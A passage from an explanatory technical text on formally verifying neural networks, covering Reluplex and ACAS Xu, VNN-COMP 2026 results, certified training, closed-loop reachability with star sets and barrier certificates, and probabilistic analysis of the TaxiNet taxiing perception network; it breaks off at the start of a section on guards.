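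Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0. If the solver temporarily allows a to be a fraction, the largest possible r is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the line from the linear relaxation. Such solvers use this easier problem to obtain bounds and then branch on a, much like the branch-and-bound method above.

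Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to postpone these choices. Their solver, also named Reluplex, treats z and r as separate variables and temporarily allows r to differ from ReLU(z). In the example, it might try x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0.5, which gives y = 1.5 and satisfies every linear constraint. But z₂ is 0, so r₂ should be 0 too. Reluplex repairs this by setting r₂ to 0, which lowers y to 1, and then adjusts other variables to bring y back above 1.2. It splits on a ReLU's sign only after repairing that ReLU five times.

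The delay helped in a comparison on two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight test questions, the slowest in 93 seconds. None of the four general SMT solvers answered more than two, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three. All eight questions had solutions, so the comparison tested the solvers' ability to find inputs, not to prove that none exist.

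### NP-completeness and what it means in practice

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Searching for a counterexample is in NP because running the network on a proposed input is enough to check it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

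Verification is this hard because a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, can be translated into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false. The network outputs the sum of one such neuron for every clause and one such expression for every variable, which is 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy all the clauses. A verifier that can decide whether the output is always above 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

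Any complete verifier will need an impractical amount of time on some networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few computer scientists expect. Interval bounds and linear relaxations avoid this problem by giving up completeness.

But the result concerns the worst case, and many useful networks are far from it. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of signs, but Reluplex proved one property for 41 networks of this size with about 1.5 million splits in total. After it split on roughly 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed the signs of all the others. Ladner and colleagues include 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

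The difficulty of a problem depends heavily on how many neurons are unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative within X. For another set of test problems in the competition, a program rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### ACAS Xu, the aircraft-collision networks

The networks that Reluplex verified come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design looks up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

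Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system advises the option with the lowest score. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation is divided into steps, and there is one network for each combination of step and previous advice.

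Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These could not cover the networks' continuous range of inputs, so Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one.

Under the first property, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Under the third and fourth properties, the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. It also proved four properties that concern one network each, for example that the advice is "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

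The second property is that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slower. Reluplex proved it for one network and found counterexamples for 35. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn after the danger has passed. The solver had worked correctly, but the specification was stricter than necessary. Reluplex also refuted the eighth property, about continuing a weak left turn. It ran out of time on the seventh, which is that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

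Reluplex took about ten days of computing in total on the questions it answered. Ladner and colleagues report results for an extended version with 186 problems, which applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and allows 116 seconds for each problem. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved every problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Vibecheck took 1 to 6 seconds on most problems and 18 seconds on one of the hardest.

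Graphics processors account for only part of this progress. nnenum, which runs only on ordinary processors, solved 98% of the problems, many in less than a second, although it gave one wrong answer. Branching is essential to these results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

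### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

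At the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), 13 tools competed on a regular track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them and won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second in 2026 with 3,108 problems solved, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

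The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (controller for a taxiing aircraft) | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 100% |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
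| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs (networks with two-valued weights) | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Challenging certified training (image classifiers) | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

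The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The same verifier left 77 of the 200 vision-transformer problems undecided, although those networks are more than a thousand times smaller. The number of parameters therefore does not reliably predict whether a verifier can handle a network. The size of the input set X also matters, and some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer benchmark already uses shallow, narrow networks with one type of layer replaced to keep verification feasible.

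These percentages don't estimate how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new network, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its problems. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they removed properties that simple linear bounds could prove. A problem can also count as solved without a correct proof, since the rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool named ACT received full points for reporting proofs of all 200 transformer properties, though no other tool proved more than 123 and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The leading tools also gave wrong verdicts. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94, a count that includes missing counterexamples.

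A simple search can often find a fault, but proving that there is none usually takes more elaborate methods. Across the regular track, the basic tool SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

### Training networks so that they can be verified

Engineers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Most image benchmarks concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel value of a given image changes by at most ε. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all such changes to each training image, and adds a penalty to the training loss if the bounds allow a wrong answer. This tends to produce tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons, but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate.

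The standard accuracy of such a network is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report both for six networks, using α,β-CROWN to check each one on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. With ε = 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

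| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

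The normal CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 classifies 57.19% of the test images correctly, but only 35.49% of all test images are both classified correctly and proven robust. Timeouts account for at most 1.34 points of the gap. So for about a fifth of all test images, the network is right, but some small change to the image would make it wrong. These networks are also much less accurate than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can exceed 95%.

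At 2/255, by contrast, the verifier's limits affect the result. The wide network appears less robust than the normal one, with 60.28% of images certified against 66.04%. But 14.33% of the wide network's images timed out, so its true figure could be as high as 74.61%, and the normal network's could be as high as 72.62%. The table therefore doesn't show which network is more robust. Over all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, or about 5%. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark based on these networks because they see verification time as a growing obstacle to progress. Eighteen of the benchmark's 60 problems come from the tasks that timed out.

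### What robustness around a data point establishes

A robustness proof covers every image in the box around a chosen one. It rules out a real type of failure, in which a slight change to the image, from sensor noise or a deliberate attack, changes the network's answer. A counterexample is also useful because it gives engineers a specific image to examine.

However, the box, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8, contains few of the changes that occur in images from a vehicle's camera. If an object with sharp edges moves by one pixel, or a shadow falls across it, many colour values change by far more than 8. The MetaRoom benchmark covers a camera that moves or turns in a room, but its example ranges are 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a vehicle's camera moves between any two frames.

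The proof shows that the network gives the same answer throughout the box, but not that the answer is correct. That judgement comes from the person who labelled the central image. A network that reported "obstacle" for every image would be perfectly robust. New frames have no labels during operation, so even a verifier fast enough to check each one could show only that the network's answer is stable, whether or not it is correct.

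A certified accuracy is a statistical estimate based on 10,000 separate attempts at proof. If new images come from the same source as the test images, the network at 8/255 will be both correct and robust on about 35% of them, give or take one percentage point. The estimate doesn't apply to images from other sources, such as a camera in fog, but each proof remains valid for its own box.

For these reasons, robustness is hard to use in a contract like the one for the braking car's perception network. There, X would be the set of all images taken in daylight and clear weather, and limits on each pixel's value cannot describe that set.

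The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what a contract requires. The five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can express "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as a range for each input and obtain a proof that covers every situation within those ranges. But the proof covers only one piece of advice. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move between advisories.

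## Proving that a learned controller keeps the system safe over time

A network can satisfy a property at every step and still steer an aircraft into a collision. For example, a property might require a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead. If the network advises a left turn one second and a right turn the next, it satisfies the property, but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. This property is open-loop, meaning it concerns a single run of the network. Avoiding the intruder is a closed-loop property, because each turn changes the position and heading that the network receives a second later.

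### Following all runs at once

A simulation follows one run from one starting state. Reachability analysis follows every run from a whole set of starting states. The verifier needs this start set, the network, the equations of motion, a set of unsafe states and a horizon, which is the length of time the proof should cover. It then repeats three steps:

1. It computes the set of outputs that the network can produce for the current set of states, with methods like those for a single network.
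2. It puts these outputs into the equations of motion, which gives the set of possible states at the next control step.
3. It checks whether this new set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, it returns to step 1, until it reaches the horizon.

If no reachable set overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the horizon from every state in the start set. Verifiers usually over-approximate the reachable sets, so an overlap may come only from the over-approximation. The verifier must then return "unknown" unless it also finds a real run that reaches an unsafe state.

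Many controllers act at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and hold their last output in between. The vehicle keeps moving during that time, so a complete proof also has to bound the states between control steps.

### How a small loss of information grows

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the controller applies the correction u = −0.5x, so the next position is x′ = x + u = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true set of possible positions shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] after one step.

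A verifier that uses intervals first computes that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], then adds this range to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. This calculation ignores the fact that u depends on x. The vehicle could reach 1.5 only if the controller applied u = +0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 1 it applies −0.5.

The error multiplies because each step starts from the set computed in the previous one. After ten steps, the true set is about [−0.001, 0.001], while the computed set is about [−58, 58]. The verifier therefore can't prove anything useful about the controller, even though the controller works well.

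### Star sets and Taylor models

Star sets avoid this loss by describing states and control actions with the same variables. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, define a star set as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

Here c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d limit the variables α. In the lane example, x = α with α between −1 and 1. The control action is then −0.5α, and the next position is α − 0.5α = 0.5α, so the range of next positions is exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

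A ReLU splits a star set in two. Suppose the controller is u = −ReLU(x), which corrects only deviations to the right. For α ≥ 0, the action is −α and the next position is 0. For α < 0, the action is 0 and the position stays at α. The next set is therefore [−1, 0], whereas interval arithmetic would give [−2, 1].

Each split can double the number of star sets, and later steps can split them again. To limit this growth, the verifier can enclose all the star sets in one box after every step. The box loses the connections between state variables, such as distance and speed, but within the next step the control action still depends on the state. The tool NNV can run with or without this boxing. According to *NNV* (2020), its analysis can be exact for linear equations of motion and ReLU controllers, but it over-approximates for nonlinear equations. Kaulen and colleagues also list a newer NNV option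 that works better for large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic because it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method.

A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. Taylor models suit curved functions, such as the sines in a pendulum's equations or a network's sigmoid activation functions. The tool Verisig, described in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020), turns the controller and its surroundings into one hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches. The existing tool Flow\* then analyses this model with Taylor models. The conversion is possible because the sigmoid function σ satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a neuron can be modelled as continuous motion. Another method fits a polynomial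 to the network's output near the current states, bounds the error and passes the polynomial and the error bound to Flow\*.

The polynomial tracks how the state depends on the starting state, but the error interval does not. Suppose a Taylor model describes the lane controller as −0.5x with an error of at most 0.01. In the simplest version of the method, the error interval grows from ±0.01 after one step to ±0.025 after two and about ±1.1 after ten. Verifiers therefore try to keep the error small from the start, often by dividing the start set into many boxes and analysing each separately.

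### An emergency brake trained by trial and error

Tran and colleagues applied star sets to a car that has to stop for a stationary vehicle. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning in CARLA, a driving simulator, penalising it for collisions and for stopping too far from the obstacle. The controller takes distance and speed as inputs, has two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs, and outputs a braking force 15 times a second.

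For the proof they replaced the simulator with two linear equations:

d′ = d − v·Δt and v′ = v + a·Δt,

where d is the distance, v the speed, a the acceleration and Δt = 1/15 second. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts braking force and speed into acceleration. They compared this model with CARLA from the same starting states and found that the two behaved very similarly. That comparison is a test, so the proof concerns the linear model and not the simulator, still less a real car.

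The second network makes the dependence problem worse, because braking force and speed both depend on the same state. Interval and polyhedron methods treated them as unrelated, and their errors grew very large after two steps. The star sets stayed tight for 50 steps. The exact version took 831 seconds, while the version with boxes took 104 seconds and had almost no error in the first 45 steps.

The specification is stricter than "no collision". At every step, the time until impact at the current acceleration must exceed the time the car would need to stop under full braking, so that an emergency stop is always possible. Tran and colleagues proved this for 60 steps, or 4 seconds, for starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from a similar start, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, 1.9 metres from the obstacle. The proof covers less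 than half that time. It shows that full braking would still prevent a collision after 4 seconds, but not that the learned controller will brake hard enough from then on.

They then raised the starting speed for each range of distances until the proof failed. The table compares some of the results with the highest speed from which full braking could stop the car within the shortest distance in the range, calculated from their braking distance formula, v²/25.

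| Starting distance | Highest speed with a proof | Limit for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 41 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The proved speeds are far lower, especially at short range. A failed proof does not show that the car would crash, so the controller may be safe at higher speeds. But its training runs all began about 100 metres away at 25 to 28 metres per second, and it may have learned to brake gently when it has plenty of room. The formula also assumes a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, which is more than most road cars achieve.

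### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares verification tools on closed-loop systems with neural-network controllers. For the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models for the equations of motion.

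| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Control period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 0.1 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 0.2 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 0.1 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 0.1 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 1 s | No tool proved or refuted it |
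| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 10 s | 0.02 s | No tool proved it for the full start set |

The horizons are short and the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that verify a network on its own handle far larger ones, but a closed-loop verifier has to analyse the network again at every control step and carry the accumulated error forward. CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts 500 times within the horizon, and the specification requires the pole to be within 0.001 radians of upright at the end. CORA succeeded only after the start set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension, or less than 3% of its volume.

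Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear specification, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. The set of starting states probably contributes too. The fastest of them move at about 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

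The training method also affects how hard a controller is to verify. In a benchmark where a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, one controller was trained on individual states and another on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

Some verification results depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time. A fourth tool, immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, found a violation. In a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory. For one starting climb rate, the system is safe if the pilot always picks the middle value but unsafe if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft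 closer together. The specification covers every choice, so a proof for the middle value alone is much weaker than what the specification requires.

The tools proved and refuted essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Forward analysis of ACAS Xu is hard because the system switches between 45 networks and has to work over a wide range of positions and speeds. Earlier closed-loop proofs covered only small sets of starting states. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions instead.

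The analysis assumes favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

They also changed the system slightly so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. Each network then gives one answer for each grid cell. The verifier only has to run the network on each cell, without analysing its neurons, so the method works for networks of any size or type.

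The search begins with a small region of collision states. The equations of motion are linear over one second and can be run in reverse, so the verifier can compute exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier for a given last command, such as a weak left turn. It then runs the networks on the grid cells in that earlier region and keeps only the cells where a network would have given that command. The search repeats this until no states remain, which rules out the collision, or until it reaches a state where the encounter could have begun. The search doesn't require a time horizon, and one encounter it found lasts 159 seconds.

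Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 regions. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The aircraft also collided when they replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back toward that path. The Reluplex proofs about single advisories from these networks remain correct, but they don't rule out these collisions.

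Bak and Tran also found collisions by random simulation, averaging 17 in each batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found fewer than one collision per ten batches. All these collisions involved fairly slow aircraft, and the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. This matters because engineers had judged the system by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

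The same method also proved that the rounded system avoids every collision under narrower conditions, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the rounded system, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second together cover 2,400 feet in that time and could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would extend the method to continuous motion.

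### Barrier certificates

A proof that covers 5 seconds is of limited use for a cruise control that may run for hours. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) contrasts reachability with forward invariance, which means that a system starting from any state in a certain safe set is still in that set one step later, and therefore never leaves it. The proof about the underwater vehicle and the wall used forward invariance.

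A barrier certificate is a function B that marks out such a set. It has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. The system can never move from a state with B(x) ≤ 0 to one with B(x) > 0.

For a system that moves in steps, the last condition means that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the next state. For continuous motion, it is enough for B to decrease wherever B(x) = 0.

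In the lane example, let the start set be [−1, 1] and let any position more than 2 from the centre be unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is at most 0 on the start set and at least 3 on the unsafe states. If x² ≤ 1, the next position is 0.5x and its square is at most 0.25, so B is below 0 there. Checking a single step therefore proves safety for all time, and no error can accumulate over repeated steps.

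The hard part is finding B. Researchers have trained neural networks as barrier certificates, but a trained certificate remains only a candidate until a verifier has checked it at every relevant state, together with the controller and the equations of motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports that, for continuous motion, such checks had succeeded only for linear, single-layer controllers.

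### From a proved control envelope to a property of the network

Teuber and colleagues avoid the search for a certificate by reusing proofs from control theory. They write these proofs in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. In this logic, [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of program α. Safety for all time has the form

start → [(control; motion)\*] safe,

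where the star means any number of repetitions. The control part need not be a particular controller. It can be a control envelope, a rule that lists all the actions allowed in each state.

For example, a car at distance p from an obstacle drives at speed v and can brake with deceleration b. Every T seconds it either brakes fully or holds its speed. The envelope always allows braking, but allows the car to hold its speed only if

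p > vT + v²/2b.

The proof shows that the car's remaining distance p always exceeds its stopping distance v²/2b, so the car can always still stop. If the car holds its speed for a step of length T, it uses up vT of the remaining distance, and more than v²/2b is left. If it brakes fully, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so p stays larger. The inequality therefore holds after any number of steps.

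The proof also covers a learned controller that always stays within the envelope. It is therefore enough to check that the network chooses an allowed action in every state with p > v²/2b. For v = 10, b = 5 and T = 0.1, the network must brake whenever p is above 10 and at most 11 metres. This is an open-loop property of one network. Teuber and colleagues derive such properties automatically and prove that if a sound verifier confirms the property, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

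Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle the term v² because they accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, which bounds the curved constraints with straight lines and divides the problem into linear queries for an existing verifier. A reported counterexample may result from this approximation, so Mosaic checks it against the exact constraints, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear in a small enough region. For one aircraft problem, a simple division could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

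This aircraft problem concerned a vertical collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Each of its networks has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. For intruders in level flight, Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks:

| Previous advisory | Networks | Result | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb; do not descend | 2 | Proved safe | About 20 minutes |
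| Climb or descend at a given minimum rate | 6 | Unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples each | 3.7 to 5.5 hours |

In one counterexample, the system suddenly advises a descent after telling the pilot to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe, because a new advisory can bring one of the six unsafe networks into use. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe.

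Good average performance can hide such faults. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network did very well in trials, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

The method requires an envelope already proved safe. Such envelopes exist for aircraft collision avoidance and cruise control, but engineers would first have to develop one for a new kind of vehicle. An envelope can also be too strict and forbid harmless actions, so a network that violates it is not necessarily dangerous. According to Teuber and colleagues, a more immediate obstacle to further case studies is that few of the available learned controllers are safe over an unlimited time.

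## Verifying systems that see through a neural network

The closed-loop proofs about ACAS Xu and the emergency brake assumed that the controller knows the true distance and speed. A vehicle that steers by camera has to estimate such quantities from images using a neural network, which makes mistakes. A proof about the vehicle therefore needs some description of those mistakes.

### Why "every image from this position" has no formula

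Suppose an aircraft is taxiing 2 metres to the left of the centre line, and a network estimates this offset from a camera image. To verify the network on its own, an engineer would have to define X, the set of all images the camera could take from that position. The pixels vary with the weather, the wear on the paint, and the shadows of buildings. Ranges of pixel values wide enough to include all these images would also include pictures of almost anything else.

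Listing the images instead would not work, because there are about 10 to the power of 362,000 possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels (Hsieh, 2023, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*), and nobody can say exactly which of them show a taxiway from 2 metres left of the line.

The network's output is easier to specify. "The estimated offset is within 1 metre of the true offset" is exact, but it refers to the aircraft's true position, which is not part of the network's input. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as a single component that takes the vehicle's true state and outputs an estimate of it, so the requirement involves only a few numbers. But this component also includes the weather, the light and the lens. Engineers have no complete mathematical model of those, so they have to replace the component with an abstraction and use data to justify it.

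### TaxiNet and its table of errors

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Collins Aerospace demonstrated its monitors on the same kind of task. Boeing's 24-layer perception network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

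In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the probabilities of two failures by a taxiing aircraft. In the first, the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line and leaves the taxiway. In the second, it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line and becomes difficult to manoeuvre.

They first sorted positions into classes. The offset is "centre" up to 1.6 metres from the line, "left" or "right" up to 4.8 metres, and "far left" or "far right" up to 8 metres. The heading is "straight" up to about 11.7 degrees and otherwise "left" or "right". They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each class. The result is a confusion matrix. For the heading, it looks like this:

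| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row covers the 7,035 images (4,748 + 2,139 + 148) in which the aircraft was heading straight. Dividing each count by the total gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. In the model, an aircraft heading straight therefore appears to be heading left with probability 0.304. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for the offset.

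These probabilities replace the camera, the network and the conditions outside. The abstraction grows with the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the method could handle a network with billions of parameters. Engineers only need to run the network on labelled images, which developers usually do anyway.

### The chance of leaving the taxiway

With the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion added, the system becomes a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability that such a chain ever reaches a given state. The query for the first failure is

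P=? [F (cte = −1)],

where F means "eventually", cte is the offset class and −1 stands for "off the taxiway". PRISM takes every run of the model into account, so its answer contains no sampling error of its own. For a horizon of 30 steps, it needed less than 0.1 seconds.

One step is short enough to work out by hand from the paper's tables. Suppose the aircraft is centred but heading left. The controller should turn it right. It turns the aircraft further left only if two estimates are wrong at once, so that the aircraft appears to be right of the line and not heading left. TaxiNet reported "right" for 604 of the 4,084 centred images, a probability of 0.148. It reported "straight" for 91 of the 2,101 images with a left heading, a probability of 0.043, and never reported "right" for them. The probability of both errors is

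0.148 × 0.043 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

In the model, an aircraft that is already heading left and turns left again always exceeds the 35-degree limit, so the probability of that failure in this step is also 0.6%.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three movements from a centred, straight start. Almost all of the probability comes from one sequence:

1. The controller turns right although the aircraft is well placed (probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet so often reports a straight heading as left). The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right.
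2. The controller goes straight when it should turn left (0.199), and the aircraft drifts to the far right.
3. The controller goes straight again (0.172), and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The product is about 0.9%, again calculated from the published tables and code. This is very high for an aircraft, but the motion model is crude. A single turn moves the aircraft a whole class sideways, and the steps have no stated duration, so nobody can convert the number into a risk per flight.

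Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the offset and heading errors as independent to keep the model simple, and note that a joint matrix for both would be more precise. If the same glare caused both errors in the one-step example, their joint probability could be as high as 4.3%. The Markov chain also samples the error at each step independently of earlier errors. If wrong estimates cluster in successive images, three in a row will be more likely than the product of their probabilities. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) lists abstractions that account for sequences of observations as future work.

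### A guard that rejects doubtful images

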